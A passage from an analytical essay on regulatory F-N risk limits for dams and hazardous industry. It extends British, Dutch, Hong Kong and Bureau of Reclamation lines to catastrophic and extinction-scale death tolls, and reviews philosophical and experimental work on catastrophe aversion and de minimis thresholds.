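### The Bureau of Reclamation's 2022 rules

The Bureau of Reclamation has since redrawn its chart. In its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), the line is flat at 10⁻⁴ a year up to 10 deaths, falls to 10⁻⁶ at 1,000 deaths with a slope of −1, and is flat beyond that. The chart no longer has a separate box for events with more than 1,000 deaths.

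The US Bureau of Reclamation plots the probability of each way a dam could fail against the deaths that failure would cause, along with a total for the dam. Its limit is not quite an F-N limit because it doesn't draw a cumulative curve. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses both kinds of chart.

Because the line is flat beyond 1,000 deaths, a dam below it can have more expected deaths than a dam above it. Suppose one dam has a 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing each year and would kill 100 people if it did. Its expected deaths are 0.0015 a year, and it plots above the line. Another has a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of failing each year and would kill 10,000 people. Its expected deaths are 0.005 a year, more than three times as many, but it plots below the line.

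The Bureau of Reclamation gives two reasons for the flat part. One is that many of its dams have failure probabilities between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, and without a floor these would compete for funds with dams that are much less likely to fail and harder to improve. This makes sense for an owner with hundreds of dams and a fixed budget, as long as the safer dams cost more to improve per expected death averted. A dam that is less likely to fail but could kill 10,000 people might still be the better investment.

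The bureau's other reason is a comparison with ordinary mortality. In 2019 about 2.85 million of the 328 million people in the United States died, so the average chance of death was about 0.009. A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ is about 9,000 times lower. But this comparison concerns individual risk, so the result is the same whether 10 people or 100,000 live below the dam. It shows that each resident is in little danger, but it does not account for the loss of a whole town at once, which is the reason for having a societal limit.

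In practice, the floor is not a strict limit. The duty to consider practicable improvements now applies both above and below the line, and the Bureau of Reclamation expects staff to propose more of them as the potential death toll rises. A dam whose failure could cause extreme loss of life still gets extra scrutiny. Officials may leave a dam above the line alone, or act on one below it, if the engineers justify the decision well in writing.

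The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledges that its method for estimating deaths rests on about 60 past floods, none of which rapidly inundated a very large city. It also says that it set its guidelines for its own dams and makes no broader claim about how much risk society should accept. Applying its floor of 10⁻⁶ to another hazard therefore requires a separate argument.

### Four ways for a limit to stop

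These regimes, together with Hong Kong's, end their limits in four ways. Some use more than one.

| Ending | Examples | Rule for a larger event |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Hong Kong's hazardous installations, from 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁹ a year, whatever the benefits |
| Flat floor | ANCOLD in 2003, from 100 deaths; Bureau of Reclamation in 2022, from 1,000 deaths | The same frequency for every larger toll: 10⁻⁵ for ANCOLD's existing dams, 10⁻⁶ for the bureau's |
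| Special review | New South Wales dams and the Army Corps, above 1,000 deaths and below 10⁻⁶ a year; Hong Kong's landslide zone | Officials decide case by case |
| Silence | The Dutch industrial line after 1,000 deaths; HSE after its single point at 50 | None |

Hong Kong's ban and ANCOLD's flat floor have the same shape beyond 1,000 deaths, although Hong Kong's limit is 10,000 times lower. Each regulator chose how to end its limit line to suit the decisions it had to make about hazards that exceed it. Hong Kong's planners can refuse a chemical store, whereas the owner of an old dam may be able to meet a lower limit only by draining the reservoir.

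Special review sets no numerical limit that could be extended to larger events. It works when someone has the authority to examine the hazard and either order changes or accept the risk on the public's behalf. The Bureau of Reclamation can do this for the dams it owns, but there may be no one with that authority over an event that crosses borders.

Limits are easiest to misread when regulators don't say where they end, because the formulas 0.001/N² and 0.01/N give a value for any death toll. Anyone who extends either line past the regulators' own points is making a new judgement without the regulators' authority.

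## What the limit lines say when extended to a million deaths or more

The table applies the formulas for the British upper line (0.01/N) and the Dutch industrial line (0.001/N²) to 100, 1,000, 1 million and 8 billion deaths (roughly everyone alive).

Hong Kong's limit can be extended past 1,000 deaths in more than one way because it has a vertical cut-off there. The Hong Kong Planning Department ends the cut-off at 10⁻⁹ a year, the lowest frequency marked on its chart. The table uses the engineers' formula 0.001/N for the sloping part and extends the limit in three ways. The first keeps it at 10⁻⁹, the second ignores the cut-off and continues the slope, and the third restarts the slope from the bottom of the cut-off.

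| Limit line | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, 0.01/N | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
| Dutch, 0.001/N² | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |
| Hong Kong, flat floor | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hong Kong, no cut-off | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Hong Kong, slope restarted at the bottom | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
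| British limit divided by Dutch limit | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 80 billion |

At a million deaths, the British line allows one event in 100 million years. An event that kills everyone can happen only once, so for that event F has to mean the chance that it happens in a given year. The British line limits that chance to about 1 in 800 billion, and the Dutch line limits it to about 1 in 6 × 10²². In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent scaled up a radiation rule to get a figure of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which falls between the two.

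The last row of the table follows from dividing one formula by the other:

(0.01/N) ÷ (0.001/N²) = 10N

The two lines differ by a factor of ten for an accident that kills one person, because their constants are 0.01 and 0.001. For an accident that kills N people, they differ by a factor of 10N, and the extra factor of N comes entirely from the slope. The choice of anchor point matters much less than the choice of slope. For extinction, at 8 billion deaths, the two British readings of Canvey Island still differ only tenfold, while choosing between slopes of −1 and −2 changes the limit by a factor of 8 billion. This comparison doesn't show whether the steeper slope is justified.

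Extending a limit line also changes which part of an F-N curve determines whether a system is judged tolerable. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) summarises a 1997 paper that measures how intolerable a system is. For a limit line L/nᵃ, the measure is the largest value of F(n) × nᵃ / L at any death toll n. A value of 1 means the system is just tolerable. The 1997 paper objects to limit lines partly because only the worst point on the curve counts.

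Suppose a laboratory has accidents that kill 10 people at a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. It scores 0.1 against the British line and passes. Now suppose it also has a 10⁻¹¹ chance each year of releasing something that kills everyone. Its score rises to 8 and it fails. If that chance were 10⁻¹², the score would be 0.8 and it would pass. The result depends on which of the two estimates is right, and no one can tell that from the laboratory's accident record.

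### Expected deaths under a whole line

Expected deaths let us compare limits with different slopes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "risk" means this number in many disciplines.

A single type of event on the British line contributes 0.01 expected deaths a year, however many people it kills. On the Dutch line, an event that kills N people contributes 0.001/N, so one that kills all 8 billion people contributes 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ expected deaths a year, or one in 8 trillion years.

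A hazard can also have accidents of every size and touch the line at every toll. Its expected deaths then equal the area under the F-N curve, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* explains. F(1), F(2), F(3), F(4) and F(5) all include an accident that kills five people, so adding up F counts that accident five times, once for each death. For a line C/Nᵃ that runs up to a largest toll M, the total is

E = C × (1 + 1/2ᵃ + 1/3ᵃ + … + 1/Mᵃ)

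With a slope of −1, the sum in brackets is close to ln M + 0.577, where ln is the natural logarithm. It has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. Each tenfold increase in M adds about 2.3 to the sum, or 0.023 expected deaths a year to the British line's total. Extending that line from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion only roughly triples the total, from 0.075 to 0.234. Events with a million or more deaths account for 0.1 of the 0.234, or about 43%.

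With a slope of −2, the bracket never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however large M becomes, so the Dutch line never permits more than 0.00165 expected deaths a year. Extending the line from 1,000 deaths to the whole world adds about one expected death per million years. Accidents that kill exactly one person account for 46% of the total expected deaths.

On a flat line, every value of N adds the same amount, so the total is the frequency multiplied by M. The largest events account for the whole total, because a curve that stays level up to M describes a hazard whose accidents all kill M people.

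If a hazard follows a limit line at every death toll, small accidents account for most of the expected deaths when the slope is steeper than −1, and large accidents do when it is shallower. At exactly −1, each tenfold range of tolls contributes about equally.

The next table gives the totals. The row for the Bureau of Reclamation treats its 2022 chart as an F-N limit, which is a simplification.

| Limit line | Expected deaths a year, up to 1,000 deaths | Up to 1 million | Up to 8 billion |
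|---|---|---|---|
| British, 0.01/N | 0.075 | 0.144 | 0.234 |
| Dutch, 0.001/N² | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Hong Kong, floor of 10⁻⁹ | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 8 |
| Bureau of Reclamation, floor of 10⁻⁶ | 0.0056 | 1 | 8,000 |

### What the floors permit

Almost all the expected deaths in the two bottom right-hand cells come from the floor. An event that kills all 8 billion people and has a probability of 10⁻⁹ a year accounts for 8 expected deaths a year. That rises to 8,000 at 10⁻⁶ and to 80,000 at 10⁻⁵, ANCOLD's 2003 floor for existing dams.

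Eight deaths a year is a tiny number in a world of 8 billion people, but it is 8,000 times what Hong Kong's sloping line permits for a single type of accident. At a million deaths, Hong Kong's limit is ten times stricter than the extended British line, but the floor makes the two equal at 10 million deaths and Hong Kong's limit 800 times more lenient for an event that kills everyone. The bureau's floor of 10⁻⁶ meets the British line at a much lower toll, 10,000 deaths.

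The floor in Hong Kong's rule works locally and becomes a problem only when someone applies it to a population a thousand times larger. An accident that killed all of the territory's roughly 7.5 million people at a frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year would contribute 0.0075 expected deaths a year. That is as much as the whole sloping part of the line permits, so within Hong Kong the floor can at most double the total expected deaths that the rule allows.

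A floor could also fall as the toll rises, so that it always permits the same number of expected deaths a year. Hong Kong's floor permits one millionth of a death a year at 1,000 deaths. Holding that amount constant gives a floor of 10⁻⁶/N, which has the same slope as the Hong Kong line and starts at the bottom of the cut-off. It reaches 10⁻¹² at a million deaths and 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the death of everyone. Assessors would have to examine scenarios far rarer than any they now consider, and showing that a scenario falls below such a floor is even harder.

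### Whether a small enough probability can be ignored

Hong Kong's assessors may leave out accidents with frequencies below 10⁻⁹ a year. Lawyers call this kind of rule "de minimis". The legal scholar Matthew Adler defines the term broadly, as any rule that compares the probability of an outcome with a low threshold and lets the result affect the decision. In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), he argues that the main moral theories give a perfectly rational and conscientious official no good reason to use such a rule.

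His argument is simplest for an official who wants to maximise expected welfare. For any outcome O, the value of a policy is

P(O) × (welfare if O happens) + (1 − P(O)) × (welfare if it doesn't)

An outcome's weight falls smoothly as its probability P(O) falls, and there is no probability at which the weight should suddenly become zero. An extinction event at 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ a year causes 8.08 expected deaths a year, and one at 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ causes 7.92. An assessor who applies a floor of 10⁻⁹ a year counts the first in full and ignores the second.

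Adler thinks a rights-based theory should weigh a risk's benefits instead of exempting risks below some threshold on the grounds that they wrong nobody. He imagines someone who plays Russian roulette with another person for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If the bomb goes off, the player has surely wronged the victim. Driving to work also puts strangers at a small risk, but most people accept it, and Adler attributes the difference to the benefits of driving. Rules that judge a policy by its worst possible outcome are even less compatible with a threshold, because they count every outcome that has any chance of happening.

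The argument about welfare relies on expected utility theory, which Adler considers the best available account of choice under uncertainty, though he accepts that someone could reject it. Some risk theorists prefer a fixed order of principles: a decision-maker first discards unrealistic possibilities, then avoids catastrophes, and only then maximises expected value. This decision-maker would discard an extinction event at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year before considering how many people it would kill. A defender of this approach still has to explain why "unrealistic" should mean the same probability for 1,000 deaths as for 8 billion.

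The best reply to Adler, which he takes seriously, is that making decisions takes time and effort. No official can list every possible outcome, and time spent on remote ones is taken from more likely ones. Engineers already leave out some remote outcomes. Some levee designers plan for the flood that has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year and ignore larger ones, and building codes commonly consider no earthquake larger than the one expected once in 475 years. An official with limited time may be right to ignore outcomes below a probability threshold if doing so saves enough effort and rarely changes the decision.

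But saving effort isn't enough to justify a shortcut. Adler points out that flipping a coin would save even more. He also warns that ignoring rare outcomes distorts a decision if their combined probability is substantial and their consequences differ from those of the remaining outcomes. For global catastrophes, the difference in consequences is certain. The combined probability could matter too. A thousand separate threats that would each kill everyone, each with a 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of happening per year, would together cause about 7,200 expected deaths a year. A floor of 10⁻⁹ applied to each threat would exclude all of those deaths from the analysis.

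The argument that a frequency floor saves effort also weakens as the death toll rises. Analysing a scenario takes about as much work whether it could kill 1,000 people or 8 billion, but at a given frequency, an assessor who ignores the larger one leaves out 8 million times as many expected deaths. A floor that is sensible for chlorine stores could therefore be unjustified for engineered pathogens.

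Adler argues that nobody has a good method for telling justified thresholds from unjustified ones, though he doesn't conclude that every threshold is wrong. An official can't find out whether a threshold is justified as a shortcut by working out the full consequences of using it, because that would include the calculation the shortcut was supposed to avoid. Adler also considers the argument that officials can't be trusted to weigh everything correctly and need a clear rule that others can check. He finds that a threshold on probability is often hard to check, because someone has to estimate the probability and others can dispute the estimate. The dispute over whether a tank failure was credible at Hong Kong's fuel depot is an example.

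### What the limits on individual risk allow

Even if the societal limits don't extend to a million deaths or more, regulators still have limits on individual risk. Hong Kong's is 1 in 100,000 a year, which the Planning Department compares with an average yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000 of dying in a traffic accident.

When an event kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per person per year would therefore by itself allow a 10⁻⁵ chance of extinction every year, or 80,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction over a century. The British limit of 10⁻⁴ for members of the public would allow about a 1% chance per century. The Dutch limit of 10⁻⁶ for new homes would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year, the same as the bureau's floor.

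For any one person these risks are modest. TU Delft calculates that an extra yearly risk of 10⁻⁵ shortens average life expectancy by 11 days, and an extra 10⁻⁶ by one day. But the individual limit does not depend on whether the deaths happen together.

A limit on individual risk allows million-death events at very different frequencies, depending on who is at risk. TU Delft's formula for individual risk is the probability of the accident multiplied by a person's chance of dying if it happens. Suppose a pandemic kills a million people at random out of 8 billion. Each person's chance of dying in it is 1 in 8,000, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year allows such a pandemic 0.08 times a year, or once every 12.5 years. If an accident instead kills everyone in a city of a million, each resident's chance of dying in it is 1, and the same limit allows it only once in 100,000 years. The extended British line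 allows either event only once in 100 million years.

For hazards that kill everyone exposed, the societal limit becomes stricter than the individual one at quite small death tolls. The British societal line drops below the individual limit of 10⁻⁴ per year at 100 deaths, Hong Kong's drops below 10⁻⁵ also at 100 deaths, and the Dutch line drops below 10⁻⁶ at about 32. At 8 billion deaths, the extended British line is 80 million times stricter than the British individual limit. No regulator has authorised extending the societal line, which is a reasonable ground for refusing to do so, but the British individual limit alone would accept a 1% chance of extinction per century.

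### The Dutch national rule and a single event

The Dutch flood-defence committee's national rule, E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β, which the engineer Vrijling and his colleagues developed further in the 1990s, also works for one event that kills either n people or nobody. If its yearly probability is p, the standard deviation is

σ(N) = n√(p(1 − p))

TU Delft's worked example uses a variance of p(1 − p)n for an all-or-nothing event, which should have a variance of p(1 − p)n². The printed formula is correct for n people who each die independently, as in separate car crashes. For an accident that kills 100 people with a probability of 10⁻⁴, it gives a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The error matters because the rule's extra strictness towards large accidents comes from this difference between separate and simultaneous deaths.

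With one event instead of many sites, the committee's limit for rare accidents becomes

p ≤ (100β / (kn))²

With β at 0.01, the value for a danger that others impose without benefit, the national allowance is one death a year. The limit is then a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ a year for an event that kills a million people, and 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ for one that kills 8 billion. The limit for 8 billion deaths is about 110 times more lenient than the extended Dutch industrial line, mainly because the Dutch line divides the national allowance among 1,000 sites, while this calculation gives all of it to one event.

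At the limit for 8 billion deaths, the mean is about 10⁻¹¹ deaths a year, while three standard deviations come to one death, so the limit depends almost entirely on the decision to include the standard deviation. Setting k to zero, so that only expected deaths count, would raise the limit to 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 72 billion times higher. Lowering k from 3 to 1 would raise it only ninefold. The policy factor, β, also has less influence than its range suggests. Even with a β of 100, which would mean people accepted the danger as willingly as mountaineers do, the limit would be 1.7 × 10⁻¹³, stricter than the extended British line.

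Applying the rule to a global event also requires deciding whose deaths count. The committee did not have to make this choice, because a Dutch flood kills people in the Netherlands. It wrote the rule for that country, which has about 17 million people, and 100β is a national allowance. If Dutch regulators counted only Dutch deaths, they would limit the chance of a global extinction event to 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year. Counting all 8 billion deaths against the same allowance would make the limit about 220,000 times stricter. Raising the allowance in proportion to the world's population would bring the limit back to 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year.

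## Whether larger death tolls justify disproportionately stricter limits

Justifying a limit line with a slope of −2 requires a reason why one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. The usual reason, according to TU Delft, is that the public is averse to large numbers of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, trace the idea to the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from a few severe ones.

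Suppose that the harm done by an accident with N deaths is N^α. A regulator who tolerates the same expected harm from accidents of any size then draws a limit line with a slope of −α. If every death counts equally, α is 1. If α is 2, then 1,000 deaths in one accident count as much as a million deaths in separate accidents. An accident with about 90,000 deaths counts as much as 8 billion separate deaths, roughly the number of people alive, and one with a million deaths counts as much as a trillion, 125 times that number. Hardly anyone would accept this as a measure of harm, so a defender of the −2 slope has to restrict it to a limited range of death tolls or point to other losses that grow with the toll.

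### Dying together and dying separately

Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as preferring the option whose possible tolls are less spread out when the expected number of deaths is the same. The US president and vice-president follow this rule when they fly in separate aircraft, so that one crash cannot kill both.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in 1968 in which concentrating the risk may be better. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect, but they don't know which one. If they split up, exactly one of them dies. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die and a 3 in 4 chance that all survive. Expected deaths are one in both cases, but flying together leaves almost nobody bereaved. Simultaneous deaths may therefore be better when the victims would have mourned each other, though they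 are worse when the victims could have replaced each other in an important role.

Standard cost-benefit analysis gives no extra weight to deaths that occur together, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money. Most formulas for social welfare give them no extra weight either. For example, one coin toss might decide whether two people both live or both die, while another decides which one of them dies. Adding up welfare gives the two cases the same score, and so do formulas that give extra weight to people who are worse off. A formula can distinguish the cases only if it applies a curve φ to the average welfare of the whole group. With welfare of 1 for a living person and 0 for a dead one, the first case scores ½φ(1) + ½φ(0) and the second scores φ(½). If the curve flattens as welfare rises, the second case scores higher and the formula is catastrophe averse.

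Under such a formula, the value of saving one person depends on how everyone else is doing, including people whom the policy doesn't affect. Many scholars consider this a defect, and for chemical plants it is one, since the case for a gas scrubber in one town shouldn't depend on how many people are alive in another. This dependence is less odd for a hazard that threatens a whole society, because the survivors' prospects depend on how many others survive.

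In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2000) objects to judging risks by expected deaths alone, arguing that it also matters who imposes a risk, who consents to it and who benefits. The neighbours of a polluting factory may bear all the health risk and receive little of the profit, even if the country as a whole gains. This is a good reason to set a stricter limit for imposed risks, as the Dutch policy factor does. It doesn't support a steeper slope, because a person who never consented has the same complaint whether ten people share the risk or ten million.

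### Fairness and a shallower slope

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that a preference for sharing risk fairly conflicts with catastrophe aversion, even when only two people are at risk. Suppose they face independent risks of death of 10% and 30%, and an official could change both risks to 20%. Expected deaths would stay at 0.4, but the chance that both die would rise from 3% to 4%, and the chance that neither dies would rise from 63% to 64%.

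Write h(1) for the harm of one death and h(2) for the harm of two deaths together. Equalising the risks changes the expected harm by

0.01 × (h(2) − 2h(1))

An official who judges by the number of deaths and prefers the equal risks must therefore think that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one, or h(2) < 2h(1). In the harm formula, α is then below 1 and the limit line has a slope shallower than −1.

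The proof assumes that the risks are independent, which is rarely true of a disaster, where a single cause such as an explosion can kill many people. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, therefore consider Keeney's result of limited relevance to real catastrophes and extend it to dependent risks. The conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe remains if moving risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one doesn't make their fates less correlated. Otherwise an official can sometimes achieve both. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two people dies, each has the same chance of dying and they never die together.

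Regulators can also address fairness separately from the limit line. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) distinguishes the fairness of the process that exposes people to risk from how fairly the resulting deaths are distributed, and models both together with the number of lives lost. Regulators who also limit individual risk, as the Dutch do, already protect people from a disproportionate share of it, so they don't need to base the line's slope on fairness.

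Judging the largest events by fairness leads to strange conclusions. Rheinberger and Treich point out that outcomes are most equal when either nobody dies or everybody does. By that standard, the death of everyone is fairer than the death of half the population. An event that kills everyone also exposes each person to the same risk, so an official has no unequal risk to redistribute.

### Accidents as warnings

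The psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, found insufficient justification for measuring the impact of an accident by any function of N, including every version of N^α. One of their reasons is that accidents are signals of future trouble. People may learn nothing new from a bus crash that kills 30. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it convinced many Americans that other reactors were dangerous and led to stricter and costlier rules.

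This counts against a slope of −1 as much as against −2, since the size of the signal depends on how surprising the accident is. A regulator that wanted to include the signal in a limit line anyway could most simply add a fixed number of deaths to each accident's toll. Suppose the loss of confidence in an industry is as bad as 1,000 deaths. An accident that kills 10 people then counts as 1,010 deaths, one that kills 1,000 counts as 2,000, and one that kills a million counts as 1,001,000. The resulting limit line is nearly flat for small accidents and approaches a slope of −1 for large ones. The harm from lost confidence may grow with the toll, but only up to a point, because shutting down an industry can't cost more than the industry is worth.

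A related argument does support strictness at high tolls. Engineers learn from small accidents, and regulators tighten the rules before a larger one happens. If the first accident of some kind could kill a million people, society has no chance to learn from smaller ones, and if it kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it. That is a reason to demand better evidence before allowing the activity, but it doesn't determine which exponent a regulator should use.

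### What people choose in experiments

Most of the results that Rheinberger and Treich list do not show public aversion to large accidents. The 19 sets of results, published between 1981 and 2012, come from experiments in which participants took the role of an official and chose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the option whose possible death tolls vary more. Three show aversion and three are mixed.

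In some surveys, most people did not give priority to preventing large accidents. Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether to reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In 1995 Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to reduce the large accidents.

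The three results that show aversion are weaker or concern special cases. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether it is better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain or for each person to run an independent 1% risk of death. The independent risks carry a 26% chance of killing two or more people, and 100 of the 118 participants preferred the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question a few years later, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks. A French study found strong aversion, but among only 22 senior officials, who were professionally responsible for local safety. In the third study, from 2006, participants considered nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths and paid attention to the toll but neglected the probability.

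The kind of hazard seems to matter more than the toll. In 2010 Rheinberger studied choices about road accidents with one to six deaths and estimated α at 0.84, which means that six deaths in one crash counted as much as about 4.5 deaths in separate crashes. People feel they have some control over road accidents and almost none over reactor accidents. These results fit the view of Slovic and colleagues that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how seriously people take an accident.

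Some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance is also weaker than it appears from the count. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders at risk of a fatal disease. An equal division left everyone with a 10% risk, while giving all the serum to the 50 northerners left them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one participant divided it equally, which counts as catastrophe acceptance because the possible death tolls are slightly more spread out. But the variance of the toll is 9 under the equal division and 8.75 under the other, and probably no participant noticed the difference. They were choosing the option they thought was fairer, and their choices matched their answers about fairness almost perfectly.

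Wording can reverse the result. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered two programmes. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a 1 in 3 chance that nobody would die and a 2 in 3 chance that all 600 would. With the outcomes worded as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but 72% chose the certain option when the same outcomes were worded as lives saved. Druckman's 2001 version gave both the deaths and the lives saved for each programme, and 43% chose the certain option, about halfway between his figures for the one-sided wordings.

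People also react less and less to each additional death. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that participants were largely insensitive to the number of lives saved when the number of people at risk was large. They called this "psychophysical numbing", comparing it to how a person notices one extra candle in a dark room but not in a bright one. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that, because of numbing, 1,000 deaths may feel less than ten times as bad as 100. Olivola and Sagara found that people's choices about the disease also changed with the pattern of death tolls they had been shown beforehand.

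All these choices are hypothetical, and most involve fewer than 1,000 lives. Only two of the 19 results include tolls above 20,000. In one, Fischhoff (1983) varied the toll from 100 to 100,000 and found that at least 70% always preferred the gamble. The other comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose best-known example compares three problems: a 1 in a million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths and a certainty of 200 deaths. Each has 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would deal with the risk of 200 million deaths first, because he thinks losing so many people harms society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. He worries that most officials would leave it until last.

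The experiments therefore undermine the claim that the public wants a slope of −2, but they don't justify a shallower line. If numbing is a failure to grasp large numbers, it is an error that regulators have no reason to copy. Anyone arguing for a steeper line at very high tolls has to show that such events cause losses beyond the deaths themselves.

### Collapse and the ability to recover

The most likely reason for disproportionately stricter limits is that very large disasters can disable the institutions people rely on afterward. After an accident with 1,000 deaths, hospitals elsewhere treat the injured, insurers pay and courts decide who is liable. Rheinberger and Treich note that courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid impact, and that the Maldives could not fully insure against the sinking of its islands. Liability also deters companies less if they expect that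 no court will survive to hear a lawsuit.

The loss of institutions is a better argument for stricter limits than public aversion because it is a real harm that gets worse with scale. However, a regulator can easily count it twice. If a collapse leads to famine or disease, the resulting deaths belong in N, which moves the event to the right on the F-N curve. Lowering the limit because of those deaths would count them again. Only the losses that remain after counting every death, such as the loss of knowledge, self-government or the ability to rebuild, justify a lower limit.

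These losses depend on the share of a society that dies, which an F-N graph doesn't show. A million deaths spread across the world would leave almost every government and hospital functioning, but a million deaths in Hong Kong could overwhelm the city. A line that bends at a fixed number of deaths will therefore be wrong for some places. A regulator could avoid this by plotting the share killed instead.

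Suppose that world civilisation collapses if 10% of people die, and that the collapse is as bad as another 8 billion deaths. A limit line with a slope of −1 would continue unchanged up to 800 million deaths, where the permitted frequency would drop by a factor of 11. It would fall only by a further factor of 1.8 between there and the death of everyone, because the fixed loss from collapse makes up at least half of the harm. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so a regulator would multiply the loss from collapse by the chance of collapse at each toll, which turns the drop into a gradual bend. The line is then steeper than −1 where the chance of collapse is rising quickly, and shallower after that.

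This doesn't justify the Dutch slope of −2, which applies to accidents with 10 to 1,000 deaths. Accidents of that size might cause a small town to collapse, but not the world. Public anger, distrust of an industry and pressure on local hospitals are plausible reasons for extra strictness at 1,000 deaths, but none of them grows a thousandfold between 1,000 deaths and a million. The reasons for extra strictness at a billion deaths are different, and they begin to apply somewhere above the tolls that regulators had in mind.

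### Ninety-nine per cent and everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that extinction was a separate kind of loss. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills 100% (Schubert 2019, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*). He believed that the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, but he expected most people to say the opposite.

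If only deaths counted, the majority would be right. With 8 billion people alive, the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is 7.92 billion deaths, while the difference between that war and one that kills everyone is 80 million. Parfit thought the second difference was greater because a few survivors could allow civilisation to continue for millions of years, as Matthew Warren of the British Psychological Society explains, and extinction ends that possibility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has put humanity's potential at 10¹⁶ future lives or more, a figure he calls conservative.

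If each of those future lives counted as much as a present one, extinction would be about 1.25 million times as bad as the deaths of the 8 billion people alive. The limit line would keep its slope of −1 until nearly everyone was dead, then drop by a factor of 1.25 million at extinction. Kent applied a similar argument to particle colliders. Because the drop comes only at extinction, Parfit's view doesn't support a steeper slope at a million deaths unless events of that size make extinction more likely.

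People who give no weight to future lives argue that someone who is never born loses nothing. On their view, which philosophers call person-affecting, an event is bad because it is bad for particular people, and extinction is bad for the 8 billion who die in it. A war that kills everyone is then about 1% worse than a war that kills 99% of people, and the limit line has no sudden drop at extinction.

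Parfit himself raised a well-known difficulty for this view. A policy that ruins the climate over two centuries changes who meets whom, so the people born into the ruined world would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the policy seems to have harmed none of them. A defender can answer that we owe decent conditions to whoever will exist, but don't owe anyone existence. Under that principle, we have obligations to the descendants of those who survive a war that kills 99% of people, while still adding no extra weight to extinction.

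People who value future lives can still disagree about the size of the step, because it depends on whether those lives would be good and whether humanity would survive its other dangers long enough to have them. If other hazards had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, humanity could expect to last about another 1,000 years. With a constant population of 8 billion and 80-year lives, that is about 10¹¹ future lives, and the step shrinks from 1.25 million to 13.5. This argument therefore adds less to the case against any one hazard when the risk of extinction from other hazards is higher.

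Another estimate, by the judge Richard Posner, leaves out future generations. He valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. Rheinberger and Treich explain that he inflated the value of a life to reflect the horror of extinction. At the time of their review, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at about $8 million, so Posner's allowance for horror multiplied that value by about 3.5.

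### Public opinion on extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), the study behind Schubert's article, tested Parfit's prediction with catastrophes that kill 80% and 100% of people. In the main British group, which saw the unaltered question, 213 of 257 participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Only 23% of those 213 thought the difference between 80% and 100% killed was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% killed.

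| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to an extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

The figures are the percentages of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. The increase for sterilisation in the US sample was not statistically significant. Among Oxford students, the share was 37% for the original question and 77% when the question described a good future.

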